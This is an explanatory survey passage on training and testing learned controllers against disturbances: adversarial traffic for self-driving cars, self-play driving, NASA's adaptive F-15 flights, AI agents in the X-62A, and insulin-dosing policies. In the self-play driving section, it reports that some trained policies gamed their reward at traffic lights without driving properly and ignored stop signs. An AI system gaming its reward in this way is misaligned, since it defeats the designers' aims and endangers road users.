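This work did not improve the car's driving. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses could speed up training, but leave that for future study. Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's own account, also presents the work mainly as a way to make testing cheaper.

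### Training against altered traffic

Zhang and colleagues did train the car. They used 400 of their 500 scenes for training and kept 100 for testing. Policies with the same learning algorithm trained on recorded traffic alone or on one of three kinds of attack:

| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary test scenes | Crashes, dangerous test scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
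| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks updated as the car learned (CAT) | **13.4%** | **28.2%** | 72.5% |

The exposed car crashed about a third less often in both kinds of scene and got about as far along its route. The hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but partly by making the car overcautious, so that it covered less of the route and had fewer chances to crash. Updating the attacks also helped, which supports the idea from the grid experiments that a policy trained against a fixed opponent may keep weaknesses that opponent doesn't expose.

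These crash rates are far higher than any real driver's because the scenes involve complex interactions and the policies learned to drive from only 400 of them. The rates are useful for comparing methods but don't predict crashes on the road.

CAT's dangerous test scenes were new, but they came from the same generator that produced its training attacks, this time aimed at whichever policy was driving. A stricter test would use scenes that were already dangerous when recorded. *RCG* includes 100 of these, along with 100 ordinary scenes, all held out from training.

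Mei and colleagues repeated the comparison three years later with 382 training scenes and 98 test scenes. They gave every policy the same limit of a million training steps and averaged the results over several random starting points. The table includes the standard deviation across those runs:

| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary test scenes | Crashes, dangerous test scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes |
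|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7 ± 2.7% | 40.3 ± 1.5% | 73.7% |
| CAT-style attacks | 16.0 ± 1.3% | 35.8 ± 2.0% | 75.7% |
| Avoidable attacks, chosen at random | 14.8 ± 2.6% | 33.3 ± 1.3% | 77.8% |
| Avoidable attacks, matched to the policy | **11.8 ± 1.8%** | **31.4 ± 3.5%** | **79.3%** |

CAT-style training again reduced crashes in dangerous scenes, but by 11%, compared with 35% in the original experiment. Removing unavoidable attacks seems to have produced a small further improvement, though the 1.2-point gain in ordinary scenes is smaller than the variation between runs.

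In the last row, a second network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and training favours scenes where the policy will probably fail. For example, a scene with a predicted success rate of 20% is eight times as likely to come up as one with 90%. The program also introduces new attacks gradually. No episodes include one at first, but halfway through training, 90% do.

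The full method had 37% fewer crashes than recorded traffic in ordinary scenes and 22% fewer in dangerous ones. This is good evidence that exposure can improve a simulated car without harming its performance in ordinary scenes. However, the prediction network needed its own training beforehand, with help from two expert policies, so total computing was not equal. The attacks in the test were again deliberate manoeuvres by other vehicles, so the experiment did not test a pedestrian stepping out or a sensor failing.

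The best share of dangerous scenes in the training data depends on the test. *RiskStage* fine-tuned three driving models on mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% dangerous scenes. In an *open-loop* test, where the model plans a path but its plan does not affect what happens next, all three models had the fewest collisions in dangerous scenes after training on dangerous scenes alone. In a *closed-loop* test, where the model drives and its early mistakes change what it faces later, all three scored highest with 25% or 50% dangerous scenes. The closed-loop test had only ten scenes, but it is closer to real driving, and the result suggests that models should not be trained on emergencies alone.

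### Self-play on a very large scale

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a neural network in simulation without staging near-crashes or using any recordings of human drivers. Up to 150 simulated cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians shared a map, and the same network controlled all of them. In under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, they covered 1.6 billion kilometres, the equivalent of 9,500 years of driving.

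Much of the stress on the policy came from variety among the road users. The program gave each road user its own reward, with random weights on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No road user could see the others' settings, so the policy had to handle neighbours whose next move it couldn't predict. The simulator also added errors to each road user's readings and movements.

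Most of the driving was still uneventful, so the learning algorithm discarded up to 80% of the data and kept moments when the chosen action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This resembles dense reinforcement learning, but that method trained the test traffic, while this one trained the driver.

The policy beat the previous best result on three independent benchmarks without training on any of them. On one, which starts from recorded scenes and uses simple driving rules to control the other vehicles, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In 41.7% of the collisions, the car was already in contact with something when the scene began, typically a pedestrian. In another 55.6%, a vehicle controlled by the benchmark caused an unavoidable collision, for example by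 swerving into the car. The researchers may have judged the policy generously, but they published videos of all the collisions.

Their best-known figure is an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable because the team set every vehicle in the long test to prioritise safety and reduced the random errors in their movements. The policy was therefore driving among careful copies of itself.

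The study also didn't include a policy trained at the same scale with uniform, well-behaved traffic, so its results don't separate the effect of difficult neighbours from the effect of 1.6 billion kilometres of practice. *DriveZero* (2026) more directly compares training a policy as the only learning car in a scene with self-play, in which the same policy also controls up to ten other vehicles. Average results over six evaluations were similar, although self-play had twice as many training updates, each from fewer simulated worlds. Adding extra perturbations, data augmentation or both to self-play didn't improve the average score, which was 93.1 for plain self-play and between 92.2 and 92.4 for the other versions.

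Traffic made up of copies of the policy may also be unusually cooperative, even though it becomes more competent, and the interactions harder, as the policy improves, which is why *TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), an attempt to build on Apple's work for use in the Estonian city of Tartu, produced policies that relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The policies also ignored stop signs and found ways to earn reward at traffic lights without driving properly. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce effective driving conventions that people don't share, so they add a small amount of human driving data.

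The Apple policy received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to camera images and reports that the resulting skill transfers to real-world images after a small adaptation. Those tests used benchmarks rather than public roads.

PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it uses self-play to train its automated trucks for rare combinations of events, such as a hesitant driver on a slip road, a texting driver drifting out of lane and a car braking hard ahead. This is evidence that industry considers the method useful, but it doesn't show how many crashes the training prevents.

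### What crash figures from real roads can show

A fleet's record on public roads can show whether it crashes less often than human drivers do in similar conditions. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles may be enough to compare rates of crashes and injuries, but that comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions or more. Even an excellent record can't show how much training on simulated near-crashes contributed, because an automated fleet also differs from human drivers in its sensors, maps, speeds and routes, and alcohol and fatigue never impair its driving.

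Isolating the effect of near-crash training would take two fleets with the same cars and routes, one of them running software trained without near-crashes. If the training reduced reported crashes by 20%, from 190 to 152 per 100 million miles, each fleet would have to drive about 190 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level. This estimate uses the standard formula for comparing two rates. Detecting a 20% reduction in deaths would take about 32 billion miles per fleet. The developer would also have to deploy software it believed to be less safe.

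*Disengagements*, when the automated system hands over control or a safety driver takes it, are more frequent than crashes, so they are easier to compare. Feng and colleagues cite a rate of about two per 100,000 miles for a leading vehicle in California's 2021 reports, roughly ten times the human crash rate. However, disengagements depend on how readily safety drivers step in, and most would not otherwise have led to crashes.

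A more practical experiment would use the test-track method of Feng and colleagues. Engineers could install two versions of the same software in one car, one trained on simulated near-crashes and one not, surround the car with virtual traffic and estimate both crash rates from a few hundred tests. With the precision the team achieved, about 30%, the experiment would detect only a large difference between the versions. Detecting a smaller difference would take more tests, but still far fewer than on public roads.

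## Aircraft flown with faults simulated in flight

In 2006, NASA flew an F-15 with simulated damage. Software held part of the tail still, as though it had jammed, while a neural network adjusted the controls to compensate. Nothing was broken, so the pilot could end the fault by switching off the software that simulated it.

The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, was based at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, 2006), written by the project's engineers and pilots, describes the adaptive system's first flights. Pilots have occasionally landed badly damaged aircraft through great skill and luck, and the team hoped that adaptive controls would reduce the need for both.

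### Imitating damage in a healthy aircraft

An F-15 has two stabilators, movable horizontal tail surfaces that provide most of its control in pitch (nose up or down) and roll. NASA's aircraft had no mechanical linkage between them and the pilot's stick, so the software could imitate a jam by sending the left stabilator a constant command. The command held the surface at its trim position, the one needed for steady flight, or at 2 or 4 degrees from trim.

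With only the right stabilator moving, pulling the stick produces half the usual pitching force and also rolls the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that pulling the stick caused more roll than pitch.

The second fault made the aircraft less stable. This F-15 had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, which normally moved with the angle of the oncoming air to keep the nose steady. The software multiplied this movement by a chosen factor. At a factor of 1 the canards worked normally, at 0 they stopped responding, and at −0.5 they moved half as far as normal, in the wrong direction.

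The simulated faults imitate a jam or a loss of stability well, but a collision that tore off a stabilator would also change the aircraft's weight, drag and strength.

### How the neural network adapts

The control system starts with a *reference model*, a formula for how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. A simplified model of the real aircraft, run backwards, calculates which control-surface movements should produce that response. A PID controller corrects the remaining error. The neural network then adds a further correction, a weighted sum of signals such as the pitch command, roll command and accumulated error.

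Eighty times a second, the network changes each weight w by

Δw = −G(e·b + L·|e|·w)·Δt.

Here e is the error, signed so that the weight change reduces it, b is the signal that the weight multiplies, G sets the speed of learning, and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. The L term pulls the weight toward zero so that it doesn't grow without limit.

Suppose the aircraft responds too weakly, so e is −4, and b is 2, G is 0.1 and L is zero. The weight rises by 0.01 in one step, and would rise by 0.8 over one second if the error stayed the same. But the growing correction should shrink the error and slow the learning.

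The network adjusts its weights without receiving a diagnosis of the fault. For example, if the aircraft rolls whenever the pilot pulls the stick, the weight that links pitch commands to the roll correction should change until the unwanted roll is small.

Small errors occur in healthy aircraft too, so the engineers gave the network *dead zones*, ranges of error that it ignores. They measured the errors during fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulated healthy aircraft and set each dead zone 20% above the largest error. If the largest error was 2.5, for example, the network ignored anything below 3.

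### Better stability, but mixed results with a jammed tail

Two test pilots flew each fault with and without adaptation. In one task they held a position beside another aircraft, and in a second they kept a gunsight on an aircraft in a 3g turn. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 count as Level 1 handling, 4 to 6 as Level 2, and 7 to 9 as Level 3.

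The table shows the ratings for holding a precise position in formation. When the aircraft had no fault, Pilot A gave it a 2, and Pilot B gave it a 1.5 on the canard flight and a 2 on the stabilator flight.

| Simulated fault | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard factor −0.5 | A | 3 | 2 |
| Canard factor −0.5 | B | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator jammed at trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
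| Stabilator jammed at trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator jammed 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| Stabilator jammed 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator jammed 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| Stabilator jammed 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The team aimed for an improvement of one whole level, but most of the faults left little room for it because the conventional part of the controller handled them fairly well on its own. The canard fault was also milder in flight than in the simulator.

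A later version of the software allowed stronger canard faults. Bosworth (2008), in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured their effect on the *phase margin*, which is how much further the controls could lag, as an angle within one cycle, before their corrections fed an oscillation instead of damping it:

| Canard factor | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
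|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° |

Adaptation did not change this margin with the mildest fault but nearly tripled it with the most severe. This result, which doesn't depend on a pilot's opinion, is the project's clearest evidence that adaptation can help.

With a jammed stabilator, adaptation usually improved the pitch response. In one of Pilot A's flights, it also reduced the unwanted roll from pulling on the stick by about 30%. But Pilot B experienced *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. In the gunsight task, with the stabilator jammed 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's precise-tracking ratings worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll.

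Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation in formation flight to an incomplete adjustment by the network. It had learned to feed roll commands into pitch, which reduced one kind of unwanted motion but distorted the roll response. They calculated that a larger change to a weight in the roll network would have restored a normal response. That weight barely changed because, even while the aircraft was oscillating, the errors stayed inside its dead zone, the range in which learning is blocked to prevent needless changes.

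### What the engineers changed

The engineers made five changes, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009) describe in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The most important was probably to stop using the PID controller's output as an input to the network. That output came from the same error that drove the learning, so the two signals usually had the same sign and pushed the weight in one direction. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer also caused errors that no weight could remove. The weight kept growing in response, and the corrections became strong enough to cause oscillations.

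They also replaced the separate dead zones for each input with one per axis, set at 2 degrees per second for roll. The revised network learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, its weights decayed over time, and it used the aircraft's sideways slip to correct yaw.

Before flying with the smaller dead zone, the researchers tested it on recordings from the earlier flights and found that it let through errors the old one had blocked. They then tested it in the simulator. After the new flights, they replayed the pilot's recorded movements in the simulator, and the simulator's response closely matched the aircraft's.

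With the left stabilator jammed at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a series of banked turns was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation and about the same or worse with the original network. It was 7 degrees per second with the revised network. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with the revised network. These averages come from few ratings, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive result would need more.

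The jammed stabilator was also one of the faults that had revealed the problem, so it was not a held-out disturbance. Bomben and colleagues had already found that the original system needed a lot of tuning, which they say "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### Adapting to a fault and learning from it

In these flights the network adapted to a fault while the fault was present. Pilot A noticed a clear improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flying with the stabilator jammed at trim, and the recorded weights changed at the same time. This shows that the controller can recover some performance, but not that the experience prepared it for the next fault.

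Practice during a fault had inconsistent effects. Before some of the gunsight tests, the pilot moved the nose up and down to train the network. With this practice, Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 4 to 3 when the stabilator was jammed 4 degrees from trim, but worsened from 3 to 5 when it was jammed 2 degrees from trim.

The weights didn't always settle, either. When Bosworth repeated one test manoeuvre without resetting them, they kept changing. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its corrections became stronger, which reduced the safety margin against fast oscillations.

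NASA's flight papers report no test of whether a network that had adapted to one fault handled a different fault better than a fresh network. The lasting improvement came from the engineers, who used the flight data to redesign the network, and from the pilots. With the stabilator jammed at trim and no adaptation, Pilot A's rating for precise flying improved from 5 on the first flight to 3 on a later one. Pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, apparently without realising it.

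Practice also complicates the comparison, because the pilots normally flew each fault first without adaptation and then with it. This order should have favoured the adaptive system, which makes its poor results with the jammed stabilator more convincing. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not already practised on milder faults.

### Five layers of protection

The engineers rehearsed the faults in simulators before each stage of flying because the network posed a danger as well as the fault. It ran on a single computer with no backup, and an error there could suddenly drive a control surface to its limit. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes simulating each manoeuvre repeatedly, with the error inserted half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. If any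 part of the airframe exceeded 80% of its design load in simulation, the engineers flew the test only if further analysis showed it was safe.

The test team then restricted the aircraft to altitudes between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and speeds below Mach 0.95. The pilots rated its handling at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The team started with the mildest faults, and the pilots flew formation two aircraft widths from the other aircraft, farther than normal, in case the system disengaged unexpectedly. Engaging a fault and the network could take 14 switch and button presses, and control room staff checked each selection.

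Automatic limits disengaged the network if the aircraft moved outside set ranges of speed, altitude, rotation or acceleration. In simulation, these limits acted too slowly. When a false command pitched the nose up, the system disengaged at 6g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5g.

The engineers solved this with a *floating limiter*, which monitors the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. The command can change quickly within a window that moves slowly, so the window can drift to allow the large, lasting correction that a jammed stabilator needs. If the command moves quickly to the edge of the window, the limiter slows it and stops the network from learning. If the command stays there for a fraction of a second, the network disengages. With the limiter, acceleration in the same simulated failure peaked at about 2.3g. In flight, the limiter caused no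 unnecessary disengagements during normal flying, though it disengaged the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively.

After a disengagement, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller, which ran on four redundant channels. Changing controllers could jolt the aircraft, so the pilots deliberately switched off the research system during hard turns and rolls. They found the resulting motion mild.

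The pilot was the last layer of protection and had three ways to disengage the system. An aircraft can also develop a real fault during a simulated one. Pilot A's first flight with the simulated stabilator jam ended early because a control channel failed before the pilot could try the adaptation.

### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

In December 2022, the US Air Force began flying machine-learning agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, describes the move from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in under three years.

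The agents made 12 flights that month against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers had trained the agents in simulation and used the flights to see how the real aircraft differed from the simulated one. Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's programme, said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that there were no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

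The team could revise an agent using flight data and fly the new version within hours. AFRL credits this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which allowed frequent changes without raising airworthiness problems. Engineers could also switch between agents in minutes. NASA's team had less flexibility. It could change learning rates and dead zones through configuration files without rebuilding the flight software, but its redesigned network took much longer.

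Within a year of the first installation, the agents were flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance covered in just over a second.

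These figures show how quickly engineers can move lessons from flight into software. The public accounts give no comparison with an agent that lacked the revisions, so they don't show how much each revision improved the flying. They also describe varied starting positions and opponents rather than injected faults. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that in a separate 2024 trial with a human pilot, a runtime shield passed all 14 of its tests, including deliberate attempts to break its limits.

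*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A had not yet worked with real sensors or uncooperative opponents, and that testing autonomy in fast jets remained slow. In 2026, agents flying the X-62A made 27 intercepts over eight flights, guided by a real sensor, an infrared pod (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The targets included a real T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

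In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet, with a person supervising. Several F-16s are being converted this way, so engineers could eventually fly copies of the same agent in two similar aircraft, revise only one copy after each flight, and compare how the two copies handle a new fault.

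## Insulin-dosing systems tested on virtual patients and supervised challenges

Researchers have deliberately disturbed learned insulin-dosing systems mostly on virtual patients, and have moved to people in small, supervised trials, because a dose can't be taken back. After a pump stops delivering insulin, the insulin already given keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, whereas NASA's pilots could end a simulated fault by switching it off.

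People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin and have to inject or pump it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) explains that too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which causes chronic illness, while too much can lead to coma or death. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts a slow background flow of insulin, called *basal* insulin. Before a meal, the user normally estimates its carbohydrate content and takes a larger dose, called a *bolus*.

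Studies usually report *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and *time low*, the percentage below 70. Both figures matter because a system can increase time in range by dosing more aggressively while also causing more lows.

A common risk formula reflects how much more dangerous lows are. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

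risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]².

G is glucose in mg/dL. The risk is zero at about 112. It is 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and about 22 at both 50 and 250, so a reading 20 points below the 70–180 range counts as much as one 70 points above it.

### The UVA/Padova simulator

The standard simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in the early testing of automated insulin delivery, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each is a set of numbers for how one body handles food, glucose and insulin, drawn at random from distributions that represent people with type 1 diabetes.

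*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes the simulator's four connected parts: a patient, a glucose sensor with its errors, a controller that chooses the dose, and a pump. A simulated day takes less than two seconds to run. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* notes that the software package many researchers use comes with only 30 virtual patients, ten in each age group. Studies therefore often report results for ten adults.

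The regulator accepted the simulator, but its 2008 version underestimated episodes of low glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In 2013 the developers changed how it modeled insulin's action at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The same meal still produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and a new model of sensor error, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

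A policy trained on the first version of the simulator would have practised on virtual patients who developed low blood sugar less readily than real people do. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. It recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

### How one meal can go wrong

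Researchers can disturb a virtual patient's meals, body or equipment. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* shifts meal times by up to 30 minutes, varies meal size and absorption speed, changes insulin sensitivity over the day, and adds errors to the user's carbohydrate estimates. Other studies add exercise, illness, faulty sensors or leaking pumps.

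To illustrate the effect of such disturbances, suppose a woman with a glucose level of 120 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. Every 10 grams raises her glucose by 40 points, and every unit of insulin lowers it by 40, so she needs 6 units to return to 120. Her pump adds one unit for every 40 points her sensor reads above 120.

| What happens | Insulin taken | Glucose afterward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
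| Everything is correct | 6 units | 120 | 0.1 |
| She estimates 40 grams | 4 units | 200 | 12 |
| She estimates 80 grams | 8 units | 40 | 36 |
| The sensor reads 40 points too high | 7 units | 80 | 4 |
| Exercise has made insulin 25% more effective | 6 units | 60 | 14 |

Overestimating a meal by 20 grams is three times as risky for the patient as underestimating it by the same amount. If she takes the 6 units and then misses the meal, nothing offsets the insulin and she faces an emergency. A controller that detects the fall in her glucose can stop the basal flow, but the bolus keeps working, so she also needs to eat something sugary. A useful policy therefore has to be cautious before the cause of the problem has been identified.

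### Learned policies on virtual patients

Policies trained with disturbances have often beaten standard treatment in simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* trained policies to dose insulin without information about meals. Compared with conventional control on 30 virtual patients, the policies reduced median glycemic risk from 8.34 to 4.24 and total time with low blood glucose from 4,610 simulated days to six, according to figures in *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing*. Average risk fell by a further 24% as meals became more predictable. This suggests the policies learned the patients' routines, which would help less on days when a patient departed from them.

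*Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a learned controller with standard therapy that suspends insulin when glucose is low. The controller raised time in the target glucose range from 77.6% to 80.9% in ten virtual adults and from 55.5% to 65.9% in ten virtual adolescents. The comparison does not show that disturbances during training caused the improvement.

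*Data-Driven Robust Reinforcement Learning Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2023) tested its trained policies on 60 simulated days of unannounced meals and exercise, with more variability than during training. The policies caused no severe lows, while virtual patients on another learning method's policies had severely low blood glucose for an average of 0.8% to 1.8% of the time. This is good evidence for the learning method, but again there was no comparison with the same policy trained without the disturbances.

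Some results also leave out the hardest cases. The bolus calculator study excluded one virtual patient from its analysis because training had failed for that patient, although a real hospital patient in the same situation would still need insulin.

### One patient's policy in another patient

Kwon and colleagues measured the effects of training a policy on too narrow a range of experience, using eight reinforcement-learning methods designed to obey safety limits. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient, then tested it on nine unfamiliar ones. There were separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, and for three combinations of diabetes type and treatment.

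For seven of the eight methods, time in range was between 83% and 89% for the training patient and between 74% and 78% for the unfamiliar ones, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth method kept patients in range less than 40% of the time in both tests. Obeying the safety limits in training did not make the policies safe for other patients. Because every policy trained on one patient, the experiment does not show how much of the loss training on a more varied group would have prevented.

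Kwon and colleagues added a shield instead of retraining the policies. For each dose a policy considers, a neural network predicts glucose over the next two hours, and the shield makes the dose less likely if the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL. The 10-point margin above 70 allows for prediction errors. For example, if the prediction is no more than 10 points too high in 95% of cases, a permitted dose has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at 70 or above over those two hours.

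In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the methods and made almost no difference for the other two. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse. It corrected high glucose so strongly that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

The predictive shield has a weakness at low glucose levels, where the danger is greatest. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the researchers switched off its predictions because small errors made it recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrate. The researchers also warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the predictions wrong, so the shield may fail during some of the disturbances when a patient most needs it.

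### Small daily changes to a controller's settings

A conventional controller can also learn from deliberate disturbances. In *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026) tested a method without reinforcement learning on 100 virtual adults. The method makes small daily changes to two settings. One scales the background insulin, and the other determines how strongly the controller limits additional insulin while earlier doses are still active.

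The background setting moves up by 0.1 one day and down by 0.1 the next, while the caution setting changes direction every two days. All four combinations occur within four days, so the program can separate the effects of the two settings. It gives each day a risk score, estimates how the score depends on each setting, and moves both settings in the direction that should reduce risk.

The best size for the daily change is a compromise. The paper's limit on the estimation error is proportional to

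ν/c + Lc/2,

where c is the size of the change, ν is the random variation from day to day, and L measures how quickly the effect of a setting changes as the setting moves. Doubling c makes the effect easier to distinguish from an unusual lunch or a bad night, which halves the first term. But it also doubles the second, because the program is comparing settings that are further apart.

When meals and insulin sensitivity varied, time in range after 17 weeks was 71.2% with adaptation and 67.5% without it, a difference of about 52 minutes a day. Time below range was about 1.4% either way. An older method that adjusts only the total amount of insulin barely changed time in range but reduced time below range to 1.0%, which some patients might prefer.

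The adaptation also seemed to work better on varied days than on identical ones, adding 3.1 points of time in range by week eight compared with 1.7. However, it reduced time with low blood sugar only on the identical days. The schedules also differed in meals and snacks, so the extra gain may not have come from the variation itself.

### An agent that remembers earlier faults

In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether one disturbance prepares a system for the next. They built their own simulator, in which a language-model agent doses insulin, requests fingerstick tests and replaces faulty equipment. Its 212 tasks include leaking pumps, biased sensors, missed meals and illness. A score from 0 to 100 combines how long glucose stays in a narrow range of about 72 to 144 mg/dL, how long it is low, and how steady it is.

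An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 73.5, compared with 71.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source controller. Agents using four other models scored lower than OpenAPS.

In a separate week-long experiment, the model and the virtual patients stayed the same, but what the agent remembered from one day to the next differed:

| What the agent kept | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
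| Nothing | 72.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 | 71.1 |
| Its notes | 73.1 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Notes and a plan from a daily review | 72.7 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 78.7 |
| Notes, plan and a check on earlier plans | 74.3 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 79.0 |

The agents began at about the same level, and by day seven those that reviewed their experience were about 12 points ahead of the one that remembered nothing. None of them lost points for low glucose. This is promising evidence of learning from experience, but it comes from one run on each of six patient scenarios. The agents also stayed with the same patients, so they may have learned about those patients' bodies rather than how to handle a new fault.

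This learning can be uneven, as two runs show. In one, a girl's sensor read about 94 when her true glucose was about 50. The agent discovered the error with a fingerstick test and gave her carbohydrate. The next morning it remembered the error, tested again, and found another low glucose level. Over three days, her glucose was below 70 for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

In the other run, a leak reduced insulin delivery to 15% of the intended amount. The agent replaced the tubing and needle after almost 13 hours, which fixed the problem. The leak returned twice, but the agent never replaced them again. It attributed the problem to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept giving more insulin, 59 boluses in all. OpenAPS controlled glucose better in this case.

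### Supervised meals and exercise

Meals are among the mildest ways to disturb a dosing system in real people. In *Postprandial Glycemic Control With Automated Insulin Delivery With Control‐IQ Technology*, Marigliano, Piona and colleagues (2026) studied 25 adolescents who used a commercial pump. On separate days, each participant ate a standard meal, a high-fat meal and a high-protein meal of 745 kilocalories each. They took an insulin bolus based on the meal's carbohydrate content 15 minutes before eating, and the researchers tracked their glucose for six hours.

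This tested a finished product and did not train it. The pump's software, Control-IQ, adjusts insulin delivery to the user's glucose but does not use reinforcement learning. A 2026 review, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, describes reinforcement learning as an emerging research tool rather than an established part of routine automated insulin delivery.

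Exercise can be more dangerous because glucose may keep falling after the person stops. Suppose it falls by 2 mg/dL a minute and sugar takes 15 minutes to halt the fall. If staff stop the exercise and give sugar when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL, it will still drop to 40. To keep it from going below 70, they have to act at 100.

*Reducing Exercise-Related Hypoglycemia in Automated Insulin Delivery with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a policy on varied simulated exercise, then improved it with a few extra training episodes for each individual. Those episodes are harmless on a virtual patient, but for a real person each might be an exercise session that needs a stopping rule like this one.

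### Reinforcement learning on a hospital ward

In 2022, doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai tried a reinforcement-learning system on 16 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the system on records from 12,981 patients (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). One network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin. A second learned to choose doses by practising on those predictions and imitating doctors' past decisions. Any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL received the lowest possible reward.

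Before the trial, the team compared the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions on old cases, then had specialists review recommendations at the bedside. During the trial, a doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Treatment lasted up to five days. The team excluded pregnant women, patients awaiting surgery and those with acute complications of diabetes.

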